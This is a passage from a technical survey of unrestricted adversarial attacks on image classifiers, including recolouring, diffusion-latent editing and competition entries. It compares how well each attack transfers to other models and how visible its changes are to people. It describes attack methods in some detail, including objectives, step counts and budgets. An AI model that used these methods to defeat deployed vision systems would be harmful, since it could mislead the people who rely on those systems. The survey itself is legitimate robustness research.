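$$x'=T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the image's average colour, $\mu_H$ is the target's average colour, and $T$ is a 3×3 matrix that makes the spread of colours match the target's. With lightness alone, $T$ would be a single number. If lightness has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 in the image, and a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20 in the target, then $T=20/10=2$. A pixel with lightness 65 becomes $2\times(65-60)+45=55$.

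NCF makes 50 such random recolourings and keeps the one that does best against the surrogate. It then adjusts the nine entries of $T$ for 15 steps, using the surrogate's gradient with momentum. Each entry may change by at most 0.2. NCF repeats the whole procedure ten times and keeps the best result. It therefore puts an L-infinity bound on the changes to $T$, but not on the changes to pixel colours.

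Yuan and colleagues tested NCF on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, with four convolutional networks as surrogates. The altered images fooled the other networks 54.5% of the time on average, 15 to 33 percentage points more than five earlier colour attacks. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, they fooled five other convolutional networks 63% of the time on average and three vision transformers 47% of the time. The convolutional networks misclassified about 12% of the unaltered images, and the transformers about 11%.

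That test compared NCF only with other colour attacks, so the results don't show whether it transfers better than a norm-bounded attack. They do cast some doubt on the early claim for ColorFool. VGG-19 misclassified only 28% of the ColorFool images made using ResNet-18, and it already misclassified 11% of the unaltered images.

Much of NCF's success seems to come from unusual colours in general. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, keeping the best of 50 random recolourings fooled the surrogate 52% of the time and the other models 34%. Adding the gradient steps and the ten repetitions raised the surrogate's rate by 32 points but the other models' rate by only 12.5, so the extra search mostly found weaknesses that the other models didn't share. Some of the 34% would probably remain if the colours were chosen without a surrogate.

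### Redrawing the picture

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Many of them work on a latent code, a compressed version of the image that a decoder turns back into pixels. To attack an existing photograph, the attacker encodes it, adds noise up to some step $\tau$ in a way the model can reverse, changes the resulting latent $z_\tau$ and lets the model finish the picture:

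$$x'=\mathrm{Decode}\big(\mathrm{Denoise}(z_\tau+\delta)\big)$$

The attacker then adjusts $\delta$ to raise the surrogate's loss on $x'$. Even a small $\delta$ can change many pixels substantially, because the model generates the picture's details after the change.

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) introduced one such attack, DiffAttack. It raises the surrogate's loss and disturbs the diffusion model's cross-attention maps, which link the words describing an image to its regions. It also keeps the self-attention maps, which relate regions to each other, close to the originals to preserve the layout.

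ACA, another attack from 2023, treats the latent codes of natural-looking images as a surface and searches along it. Computing exact gradients through the whole denoising process would take too much memory, so ACA uses an approximation called the skip gradient. Fazlija and colleagues ran ACA with its default settings of ten attack steps, 50 denoising steps and a limit of 0.1 on the change in the latent space. They still count it as unrestricted because this limit does not bound the change in pixels.

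Several papers report that diffusion-based attacks transfer well. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) found that NCF, the best attack without a diffusion model, averaged 39.6% over four models, and that the diffusion-based ACA generally transferred better, especially between different architectures. The paper's own two attacks beat ACA by 12.5 and 24.4 points. In *NatADiff* (2025), PGD and AutoAttack, which both make norm-bounded changes, transferred worst, but neither was designed for transfer, so outperforming them is weak evidence that an attack transfers well.

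### IDATA and the Latent Transfer Attack

*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares diffusion attacks with two older norm-bounded attacks designed for transfer: the random-resizing attack DI (here called DI-FGSM) and PI-FGSM.

IDATA changes the latent further into the noising process, at step 20 of 50. Attacks of this type normally store every intermediate state to compute gradients. IDATA instead keeps two copies of the latent and updates each using the other. If an update adds $g(a)$ to $b$, the program can undo it by subtracting $g(a)$, as long as it still has $a$. It can therefore recompute earlier states instead of storing them. In Pan and colleagues' test, this reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

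IDATA also changes only the low-frequency part of the latent, which carries broad shapes more than fine texture. In Pan and colleagues' ablation, adding this restriction made the images more similar to the originals but lowered average success from 67.1% to 64.4%. This suggests that the restriction does not help transfer, although they say it does.

The table gives average success rates for images made on a ResNet-50. The four other convolutional networks include ConvNeXt, a more recent design. The four transformers are ViT-B/16, Swin-B and two versions of DeiT. LPIPS measures how differently a neural network represents two images, so a lower value means the images are more alike.

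| Attack | Where it makes the change | Other convolutional networks | Transformers | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% | 5% | – |
| DI-FGSM | Pixels, within a norm bound | 61% | 20% | 0.143 |
| PI-FGSM | Pixels, within a norm bound | 64% | 32% | 0.136 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion latent | 70% | 53% | 0.137 |
| ACA | Diffusion latent | 65% | 55% | 0.378 |
| IDATA | Diffusion latent | 73% | 55% | 0.133 |

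The diffusion attacks have a modest lead on convolutional networks and a large one on transformers. DiffAttack and IDATA have about the same LPIPS as the norm-bounded attacks, so their comparison is roughly matched by that measure. However, IDATA minimises LPIPS directly as part of its loss, so its images may score better on LPIPS than people would rate them. ACA's changes are far larger by LPIPS, so its comparison with the norm-bounded attacks isn't matched.

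The surrogate also matters. With Inception-v3 in place of ResNet-50, IDATA's average over the ten other models falls from 63% to 38%, and PI-FGSM's from 49% to 33%. (The published averages for Inception-v3 are higher because they include its own errors.)

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, compare against stronger norm-bounded attacks and reach a different conclusion about DiffAttack. Their attack, LTA, uses only the encoder and decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion and skips the denoising. It adjusts the latent code for 150 steps. At each step it decodes the image, resizes and crops it in four random ways, and raises the surrogate's average loss on the four versions. Every ten steps it slightly blurs the accumulated change to the latent code.

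With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, LTA fooled eight other models 89% of the time on average. BFA, an attack that changes pixels directly and disrupts the surrogate's internal features, reached 82%, and DiffAttack only 46%. On the four transformers among the eight, LTA averaged 86.5% and BFA 72.8%.

LTA penalises pixel changes above 16/255, so it is not fully unrestricted. But the penalty is soft, and LTA exceeds the limit. Any image that stays within 16/255 has a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB, whereas LTA's averages range from 18.8 to 22.3 dB, depending on the surrogate. The limit also hardly affects transfer, since success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% when Shaar and colleagues varied it from 4/255 to 32/255. Some of the pixel change comes from encoding and decoding the image, which lowers the PSNR to 26 dB even without an attack.

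This study comes closest to comparing an unrestricted attack with a norm-bounded one at equal visibility. Eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They judged 19.0% of LTA's images to be original, and 19.2% of GI-FGSM's. GI-FGSM is norm-bounded and fooled the eight other models only 46% of the time, so LTA transferred far better at similar visibility, though with so few judges the match is approximate. DiffAttack had a low transfer rate in this study, but its changes were also much less visible, with 57% of its images judged original.

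DiffAttack's results differ widely between the two 2026 papers. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate model, it fooled Inception-v3 69% of the time and ViT-B/16 51% of the time in Pan and colleagues' test, but 47% and 29% in Shaar and colleagues'. These gaps are larger than many that papers report between attacks, and may come from differences in the images, model weights or attack settings.

### Six attacks, four other models

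Fazlija and colleagues provide a test by researchers who weren't promoting an attack of their own. They used six unrestricted attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs that show a single object and that the attacked model classified correctly with high confidence. That model was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They then measured the accuracy of four ordinary models on the altered images:

| Images | Share that fooled the attacked model | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-L | DeiT-B |
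|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| NCF | 92% | 66% | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 53% | 71% | 73% | 61% |
| ACA | 43% | 27% | 35% | 36% | 30% |

The accuracies seem to cover only images that had already fooled the attacked model, since they match a separate breakdown of how many other models each of those images fooled. NCF fooled the attacked model on 92% of the photographs and ACA on only 43%, so ACA's large apparent advantage in transfer is measured on a much smaller share of the photographs.

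The comparison changes when all the photographs are counted. NCF produced an image that fooled both the attacked model and the ordinary ResNet-50 for about 32% of them, and ACA did so for 31%. On ViT-B/16, ACA still leads by 28% to 8%. ACA's advantage is therefore in fooling models with other architectures.

This comparison includes no norm-bounded attack. NCF's results on transformers were also weak compared with those in Yuan and colleagues' own tests, perhaps because Fazlija and colleagues used easier photographs and larger transformers. Their ViT-B/16 misclassified under 1% of the unaltered images, while the smaller ViT-S in Yuan and colleagues' tests misclassified 13%.

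### Did ACA find shared weaknesses or lose the object?

Four models may change their labels for an ACA image because they share a weakness, or because the image no longer clearly shows the original object. In the second case, the new labels may be correct, and the image isn't an adversarial example.

Fazlija and colleagues' description of the images supports the second explanation. They found that ACA produces entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object drawn abstractly. *NatADiff* describes milder changes, in which ACA alters an image's semantic structure but is still constrained by what the original shows. The difference may be partly due to the attacked models, since an adversarially trained model resists small changes and ACA probably had to alter the picture more to fool it.

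The models' errors on ACA's images are also concentrated in particular images. If the four models had made their mistakes independently, about 21% of the images would have fooled all four and 1% would have fooled none. The actual shares were 53% and 17%. Either a missing object or a weakness shared by all four models would produce this pattern, so it doesn't establish which is the cause.

Pan and colleagues' results offer better evidence for shared weaknesses. ACA images made on a ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 57% of the time, while those made on Inception-v3 fooled it only 26% of the time. The two sets had changed by similar amounts, with LPIPS values of 0.378 and 0.390. If objects became unrecognisable about equally often in both sets, that can explain at most about 26 of the 57 percentage points. This assumption is uncertain, because LPIPS doesn't measure whether people can still recognise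 the object.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and lost objects probably matter more in Fazlija and colleagues' images than in Pan and colleagues'. The fall in accuracy from 99% to 27% is best read as an upper limit on ACA's transfer to the ordinary ResNet-50 under those conditions. Asking people to name the object in each image would settle much of the question. The ratings Fazlija and colleagues collected can't settle it, because they measure whether an image looks modified, and a convincing image of the wrong object could score well.

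### A competition that a norm budget won

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest with no norm limit, in which people would judge the true class of every image. Attackers would have full access to the defences, so the contest wouldn't test transfer. A 2021 competition at the computer-vision conference CVPR did test transfer, because contestants had to fool models they couldn't inspect.

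*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition's rules and results. The organisers chose 15,000 photographs that the target models classified correctly and used 5,000 in each of three stages. In the first two stages, the automatic score was the attack success rate multiplied by two measures of similarity to the originals, one based on LPIPS and the other on FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images.

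In the final stage, five people compared each successful image with its original. An image scored zero if most of them thought its content had changed. Otherwise it received up to 5 points for visual quality.

About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions, and Liu, Zhang and Zhang won with an attack that limits the L-infinity norm of the change. Its distinctive feature was choosing a separate limit for each image. It combined momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients, three techniques from norm-bounded research, and attacked eight models at once. They used a second group of eight models as a substitute for the unknown target.

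The attack began with a small budget and raised it through 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 out of 255. It stopped as soon as the second group gave the true label a probability below 1%. For example, if that probability was 30% at 4, 5% at 6 and 0.4% at 8, the attack would submit the image made at 8.

| Place | Limit on the change | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L-infinity, from 4 to 64, chosen per image | 2,210 |
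| 2 | None on pixels; mostly changes fine detail | 2,114 |
| 3 | Penalties for visible change, with very small steps | 1,861 |
| 4 | L-infinity, 32 | 1,816 |
| 5 | L-infinity, 16 | 1,805 |

The third-placed team set no explicit limit on pixel changes, but its 50 steps could change each pixel value by at most 16.6 out of 255 in total. So four of the top five entries kept every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. The second-placed entry was the exception. It rescaled the image's frequencies and altered high frequencies most, because people notice changes there less.

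The scoring helps to explain this, because it favoured small changes even without a norm limit. A recoloured car keeps its label, but it would have lost marks for differing from the original. The fourth-placed team fooled the target on 95.5% of images, but its average quality score works out at about 1.9. The winners' average was 2.85, which implies a success rate of about 78%. They won because they made smaller changes where a small change was enough to fool the target. Fazlija and colleagues classify the winning entry as a restricted attack.

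Liu, Zhang and Zhang call this approach "geometry-aware" because the budget depends on how far an image seems to be from the models' decision boundaries. In a separate experiment, the same attack with a fixed budget fooled an Inception-ResNet-v2 63.9% of the time, while the geometry-aware version fooled it 69.4% of the time with a smaller average budget. However, the researchers chose the stopping threshold by querying the target, so these figures are somewhat better than could be expected from a pure transfer attack.

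They also built an unrestricted version. It passes the image through an encoder, rescales the average and spread of each internal feature by a factor of up to 3.5, and decodes the result, which alters colours and textures. This version fooled the same target 58.3% of the time, while the strongest L-infinity version reached 82.5%. The strongest L-infinity version also did better on each of four other models without adversarial training, but the unrestricted version did better on adversarially trained targets.

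The comparison did not control for how visible the changes were. One budget is a number of pixel steps and the other is a factor on internal features, and nothing in the experiment relates the two.

### Five findings from norm-bounded work

| Finding | Evidence without a norm bound |
|---|---|
| Examples transfer | Holds |
| Transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers is weak | Holds for NCF, much less so for diffusion attacks |
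| Using several surrogates helps | Plausible, but not tested separately |
| Larger changes transfer better | Holds within an attack, not between attacks |
| Targeted transfer is harder | No test found |

Handwritten digits provide the cleanest evidence that unrestricted examples transfer. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* used a generative model to create digits from scratch that fooled one classifier, then removed any that a majority of human judges thought invalid. The remaining digits fooled other classifiers at most 22.9% of the time, or 37.0% when the attack also added a little noise. These rates are well below those for the photographs, but lost or ambiguous objects can't easily explain the transfer between digit classifiers.

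The choice of attack matters most for transfer to transformers. In Pan and colleagues' results, DI-FGSM scores 41 points lower on transformers than on convolutional targets, while ACA scores only 10 points lower. Newer norm-bounded attacks have also narrowed this gap, so weak transfer to transformers is partly a limitation of older attacks. BFA averaged 73% on Shaar and colleagues' four transformers, although it reached only 50% on ViT-B/16, compared with 71% for LTA.

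LTA's success on transformers may not come from its lack of a norm bound. Shaar and colleagues attribute it to LTA's smooth, low-frequency changes, but such changes can also fit inside an L-infinity ball. Testing a version of LTA with a strict limit would show whether the advantage comes from the kind of change or its size. Pan and colleagues' ablation suggests the opposite about frequency.

The evidence that ensembles improve transfer without a norm bound is indirect. The main results for NCF, IDATA and LTA each use one surrogate. Liu, Zhang and Zhang's unrestricted attack used three at once, but they give no result for one surrogate alone. There is good reason to expect ensembles to help, because a change that fools several models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one, whatever limit applies to the change. Liu, Zhang and Zhang do show that other techniques carry over. An existing attack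 on internal features fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 12.4% of the time, and adding random resizing, momentum and a budget chosen per image raised this to 58.3%.

For a given attack, larger changes usually transfer better. LTA's average success rate fell from 97.8% to 82.3% as Shaar and colleagues increased the blurring, which made the images look better. Similarly, NCF fooled VGG-19 58% of the time with its full colour library, but only 19% of the time without it, when it could make only small adjustments to the original colours.

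The size of the change to an image is a poor predictor of which attack transfers better, as it is under a norm bound. In Pan and colleagues' test, ACA and DiffAttack both had average success rates of about 61% over ten targets, although ACA's LPIPS was nearly three times as high.

The transfer results for NCF, DiffAttack, ACA, IDATA and LTA are all for untargeted attacks, so they can't show whether targeted transfer is harder without a norm bound. It probably is harder for recolouring, which has few settings to adjust to get the same wrong label from several models. A diffusion model can change an image in many more ways. It could add features of the chosen class, such as a dog's ears on a cat, and several models might well classify the result as a dog. But if it added enough of these features, people would see a dog too, and the image would no longer be an adversarial example.

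## Can people see the changes, with and without a norm bound?

People can often see the changes that transfer attacks make at the usual budget of 16/255, especially if they can compare the image with the original. Changes from unrestricted attacks are no harder to see. When 346 people rated images from six such attacks, they judged the images from every attack to be clearly less real than unaltered photographs. Visibility varies a lot between attacks with the same budget, and automated measures of image quality predict people's ratings poorly.

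### Close in norm but different to look at

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that p-norms don't measure what people see, because images that look alike can be far apart in p-norm and images that are close in p-norm can look different.

Slightly rotated or shifted pictures also contradict the first claim, as the shifted gravel does. Sharif and colleagues discuss small pictures of a dog and a horse that were changed in this way. Each looks much the same to people as it did before, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 pixel values differ, and a network mislabels both changed pictures.

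To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies in which 399 participants each labeled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. Separate groups saw the originals, images from an attack aimed only at the model, and images altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. If two groups label an image differently, the versions they saw can't look alike.

For handwritten digits, a member of the team made the misleading versions in a photo editor while watching the network's outputs. For photographs, a program steered one attack towards images with low structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, and the ordinary attack towards images with high similarity.

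| Limit on the change | Images | Accuracy on originals | Attack on the model only | Attack on people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels on average | Digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | Small photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | Small photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digit editor changed only about 35 of 784 pixels on average, yet hardly anyone still gave the original label. The ordinary L-infinity attack also lowered people's accuracy by 12 percentage points, even though it was designed to keep the images similar.

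These budgets are larger than the 16/255 that most transfer studies use. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 is 25.5/255, and an L2 norm of 6 on such a small picture is an RMSE of about 28 on the 0–255 scale. The studies therefore don't show that a change of 16/255 can alter what people recognise in a full-size photograph. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might stop attacks from misleading people, but point out that it might also stop them from fooling the model.

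### The smallest change people notice

People can notice a change to an image when it is still much too weak to make them misidentify the object. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* measures when people first notice a change. Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step. They stopped when the picture first looked different from the original, and they could go back to check.

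The study altered each photograph in ten ways. Two used patterns that FGSM and PGD had produced to fool Inception-v3. The other eight shifted the values of chosen pixels by equal amounts, for example in a central box, at scattered points or around the animal's eyes. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks.

If people judged by a p-norm, all just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same norm. The medians for three pairs of changes, on the 0–255 scale, show how far this is from true:

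| Photograph | Norm | Change noticed at a low norm | Change noticed at a high norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | L1 | Scattered coloured dots: 8,928 | FGSM: 1,068,581 |
| Macaw | L2 | PGD: 1,049 | All values moved equally: 4,402 |
| Cat | L-infinity | Large central box: 12 | Small central box: 35 |

No single *p* can fit all the results, although a norm with *p* of about 4.4 would give equal values for the two boxes on the cat. A p-norm ignores location, so two changes that move the same number of values by the same amount have equal p-norms for every *p*. But on the cat, participants noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 37 steps when those values were around the eyes, and at 62 steps when they were scattered over the image, probably because people look at the eyes first.

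Visibility also depends on which colour values change. On the panda, participants noticed scattered changes to 288 red values at 57.5 steps, but at 31 steps when the 288 values were the red, green and blue of 96 pixels. The 3-norm came closest to people's judgements overall, but its value for a just-noticeable change still varied considerably.

The thresholds suggest that changes of 16/255 are easy to see next to the original. Averaged over the panda image's 268,203 values, the median threshold for FGSM is a change of about 4 steps per value, a quarter of the usual budget. For PGD on the macaw, the median threshold is an RMSE of about 2, while PGD with a budget of 16/255 typically reaches 7 to 10.

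The test covered only three photographs, and it strengthened a fixed pattern instead of running a new attack at each budget. Switching between two versions of a picture also makes small differences easier to spot than seeing only the altered image does.

### Image quality at the same budget

Attacks with the same L-infinity budget can also produce images of very different quality. Zhao and colleagues used five automated measures to compare images from their 23 transfer attacks with those from plain PGD, all at 16/255. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for the other three, including ΔE, which measures differences in colour.

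| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | ΔE | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.66 | 0.175 | 34 |
| DI (random resizing) | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.67 | 0.176 | 66 |
| Momentum | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.90 | 0.290 | 48 |
| RFA (adversarially trained surrogate) | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.91 | 0.226 | 60 |
| CDA (generative) | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.02 | 0.337 | 1,099 |
| BIA (generative) | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.88 | 0.400 | 230 |

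All 23 attacks did worse than PGD on every measure, except that RFA had a better SSIM, probably because its smooth changes leave the edges in the picture intact. But DI matched PGD almost exactly on everything except FID, and it transferred far better.

The five generative attacks, which train a network to produce the changes, had the five worst FID scores, but they are also among the best at transferring. They tend to add much the same pattern to every image, and almost all of CDA's images were labelled "harp".

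Zhao and colleagues then asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples to judge 3,000 pairs of altered images. The pairs came from ten photographs and covered every combination of the 24 attacks, including PGD. For each pair, the students chose the image with higher visual quality or said the two were similar. The generative attacks ranked worst, as they did on FID.

This is useful support for the measures, but the students only compared altered images with one another, so their answers rank the attacks without showing whether any of the changes were invisible. The sample of ten photographs is also small. The finding that nearly every attack looks worse than PGD rests mainly on the automated measures.

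Zhao and colleagues conclude that transferability may conflict with stealth. The apparent strength of this conflict depends on how stealth is measured. Across the 25 rows of their results, the rank correlation between FID and success on DenseNet-121 is about 0.6, so attacks with worse FID scores tend to transfer better. With LPIPS, the correlation is about −0.1. On the vision transformer, the correlation is about 0.7 with FID and 0.3 with LPIPS.

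FID may exaggerate the conflict because it compares the features that an Inception network extracts from two sets of images, and an attack that transfers well is likely to disturb those features whether or not people can see the change. The macaw experiment suggests the same, since a just-noticeable PGD change typically moved Inception-v3's features more than seven times as far as a just-noticeable change to scattered red values.

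### Image quality at the same success rate

In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) respond directly to Zhao and colleagues, arguing that the apparent conflict comes from giving every attack the same budget. PGD images may look clean at 16/255 partly because the attack achieves so little at that budget.

They made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images. Five of their seven attacks are enough to show the pattern at 16/255:

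| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 0.155 | 41 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 43% | 0.289 | 60 |
| Random resizing (DIM) | 57% | 0.296 | 76 |
| MDCSMEF | 81% | 0.214 | 112 |
| OPS | 96% | 0.293 | 143 |

The last two are newer attacks that also use gradients from points near the current image. MDCSMEF has a better LPIPS score than the momentum attack at the same budget, although it succeeds almost twice as often. But FID gets worse as the success rate rises across all seven attacks, which would be expected if FID partly measures success.

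Dai and colleagues then varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255. This gave each attack a curve of success rate against image quality, and they compared the curves at equal success rates. The stronger attacks reached PGD's 32% success rate at much smaller budgets, and at that rate they scored better than PGD on the quality measures shown.

Both results can be true because the two studies made different comparisons. Zhao and colleagues compared how the images look when every attack uses its full budget, while Dai and colleagues compared how visible the changes are when attacks reach a given success rate. A stronger attack can make its changes less visible by using a smaller budget, but not in a study that makes it use the full budget of 16 steps. In Zhao and colleagues' own data, for example, DI beat PGD on the convolutional networks with only half the budget.

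The comparison at equal success is more relevant to a real attacker who can choose the budget. The comparison at a fixed budget better represents the images behind most published transfer rates, which are usually measured at 16/255.

Dai and colleagues also show how loosely the L-infinity budget controls image quality. Gradient attacks often push many pixel values all the way to the limit, which creates coloured speckles. Their method, ST, adds a penalty for the largest change to the usual objective:

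$$\min_{\delta}\ -\mathcal L\big(f_s(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

ST keeps a second list of numbers, one per pixel value, and subtracts it from the attack's usual step. These numbers build up where the change is large, which pulls those pixel values back. In most results the largest change still reaches the limit, but Dai and colleagues think this penalty works by reducing how many values reach it.

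With ST, the momentum attack's LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198 under the same L-infinity limit, while its success rate rose slightly from 42.9% to 44.2%. The PSNR values imply that the RMSE fell from about 11.5 to 8.6, so the change to the image was about a quarter smaller in L2.

The reply relies entirely on automated measures, and Dai and colleagues themselves call for studies with people. Their success rate also averages over the surrogate and seven other models. If PGD fooled the surrogate every time, its 32% average would mean a rate of only about 22% on the other seven.

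None of the attacks they test is generative, either, so their conclusion may not hold for generative attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' results, CDA easily beat PGD on DenseNet-121 at 16/255 but lost to it at 8/255, despite making larger changes. So the attack that does better at a large budget doesn't always need a smaller change than the other to reach a modest success rate.

### How people rated unrestricted attacks

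Fazlija and colleagues used a method they call SCOOTER to test whether people can see unrestricted changes. They ran a separate study for each of six attacks, with 346 participants in total. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models.

Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test. They then read about common kinds of image editing and had to pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. In one of the six studies, each person rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 successful adversarial examples from one attack. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more items were attention checks.

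The studies measure whether an altered image arouses suspicion by itself, because participants didn't see it beside its original. An attack should pass this test more easily than the arrow-key test. But the participants knew some images were edited and were looking for signs of it, which makes them harder to fool than casual viewers.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because, with an ordinary significance test, finding no difference between altered and real images might only mean that the study was too small. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the average ratings of altered and real images differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in both directions. They based the 0.2-point margin on how much the average ratings of real images varied in their first three studies.

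| Attack | Kind | Fooled the attacked model | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

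No attack passed, and the exact margin hardly matters because even AdvPP's gap is more than five times as large. Newer and more complex attacks didn't always produce better-looking images. SemAdv only shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, yet its altered images were rated higher on average than those of every other attack except AdvPP.

Participants in the AdvPP and ACA studies rated real photographs lower and took longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 or 19 in the other studies. They apparently found these images harder to judge and became more suspicious of every image. Ratings therefore depend partly on what else participants saw, so it is safer to compare attacks by the gap between the ratings of real and altered images than by the ratings of altered images alone.

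All six attacks had full access to the model they attacked, and none was designed specifically to transfer. Fazlija and colleagues ran a seventh study with an attack designed to transfer, the unrestricted version of the attack that won the 2021 competition. It fooled the intended model on only 3.6% of the photographs. Fifty participants rated the 108 successful images at −0.52 on average and the real ones at 0.49. This gap was the smallest of the seven but still about five times the margin, so this attack failed too.

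These results may be partly due to the attacked model. It was adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255, and Fazlija and colleagues chose it so that small pixel changes wouldn't be enough. An attack on an ordinary model could probably succeed with a subtler edit. In Shaar and colleagues' study, which used an ordinary surrogate, judges found DiffAttack's images more convincing, though they had a different task.

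SCOOTER also has no norm-bounded attack for comparison, so it can't show whether a norm bound would have made the changes harder to see. The available evidence suggests that a bound often wouldn't. In Shaar and colleagues' study, judges mistook only about a fifth of the images from one norm-bounded attack for originals.

### Do more visible changes transfer better?

Fazlija and colleagues also checked whether the images that looked most real fooled fewer models. They counted how many of four ordinary models each image fooled and correlated that count with the image's average realism rating. A negative correlation means that images people found less real tended to fool more models.

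| Attack | Images rated | Ratings per image | Correlation between realness and models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 422 | 8.8 | 0.06 |
| cAdv | 893 | 3.4 | 0.08 |
| NCF | 1,839 | 1.7 | −0.03 |
| DiffAttack | 1,125 | 2.2 | −0.16 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 10.4 | −0.06 |
| ACA | 1,099 | 2.3 | −0.07 |

The correlations are close to zero, with DiffAttack's the strongest. Each study compares different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues, whose more visible attacks tended to transfer better, or Dai and colleagues, whose stronger attacks could be less visible.

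Zhao and colleagues compare attacks under the same limit on the size of the change. Some transfer better because they make larger changes within that limit or add strong patterns, and both tend to lower image quality. Dai and colleagues vary the limit until the attacks succeed equally often, so an attack with a better direction can make a smaller change.

Fazlija and colleagues compare different photographs under the same attack and settings, so visibility depends largely on the photograph. The same change may be hard to see in gravel but stand out against a clear sky. Whether the image fools other models depends on other things, such as how easily they confuse its class with another. There is therefore little reason to expect visibility and transferability to be correlated across photographs, even if strengthening the change to any one photograph would increase both.

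DiffAttack's correlation of −0.16 fits this account if some photographs needed larger edits, and the larger edits were both easier to see and more likely to fool other models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to −0.10, so the correlation is probably real, though weak.

Two features of the data may also hide stronger relations. Most images from four of the attacks had only a few ratings each, and an average of two people's opinions is a noisy measure of how real an image looks. People also rated NCF's and cAdv's images close to the bottom of the scale, and with so little variation in the ratings, a correlation is hard to detect. Fazlija and colleagues describe fooling people and fooling several models as largely separate goals. Their results support this for differences between photographs, but provide less evidence about the effect of changing an attack's settings.

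Of the six attacks, AdvPP and SemAdv produced the altered images that people rated best, and these images were the least likely to fool any of the four other models. ACA's images came third in the ratings but were the most likely to fool at least one of those models.

### How well automated measures match people's ratings

Studies with people are slow and cost money, so most papers on attacks rely on automated measures. Fazlija and colleagues checked how well 15 such measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, correlate with the average human rating of each image. Each measure scores an altered image against its original. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the images exactly as people did.

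| Attack | Best of the 15 measures | Its correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | TOPIQ | 0.46 |
| DiffAttack | TOPIQ | 0.27 |
| cAdv | PieAPP | 0.17 |
| NCF | PSNR | 0.15 |
| ACA | TOPIQ | 0.14 |
| AdvPP | TOPIQ | 0.10 |

TOPIQ, which uses a neural network to score image quality, did best most often, but its correlation for cAdv was slightly negative. Noisy human ratings can explain some of the low correlations, but not easily the one for AdvPP, which was the lowest even though AdvPP's images had the most ratings.

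Part of the mismatch may come from the participants' task. The 15 measures compare an image with its original, but the participants never saw the two side by side. A recoloured car, for instance, can be far from its original without looking edited. A better measure of difference wouldn't remove this part of the mismatch.

The similar LPIPS values of the unrestricted attacks (DiffAttack and IDATA) and the norm-bounded attacks in Pan and colleagues' test are therefore weak evidence that people would find their changes equally hard to spot.

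Measures that compare whole sets of images did even worse. One of them, a Fréchet distance calculated like FID but with features from a different network, ranked the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to people's ratings of the altered images. NCF, which people rated lowest, got the best score (147), and AdvPP, which they rated highest, got the worst (1,865).

That reversal probably overstates how wrong the measure is. A Fréchet distance tends to be higher when it is estimated from fewer images. NCF had over 2,700 successful images and AdvPP only 241, so AdvPP would probably have scored worse even if its images had looked the same. The correlations for individual images don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

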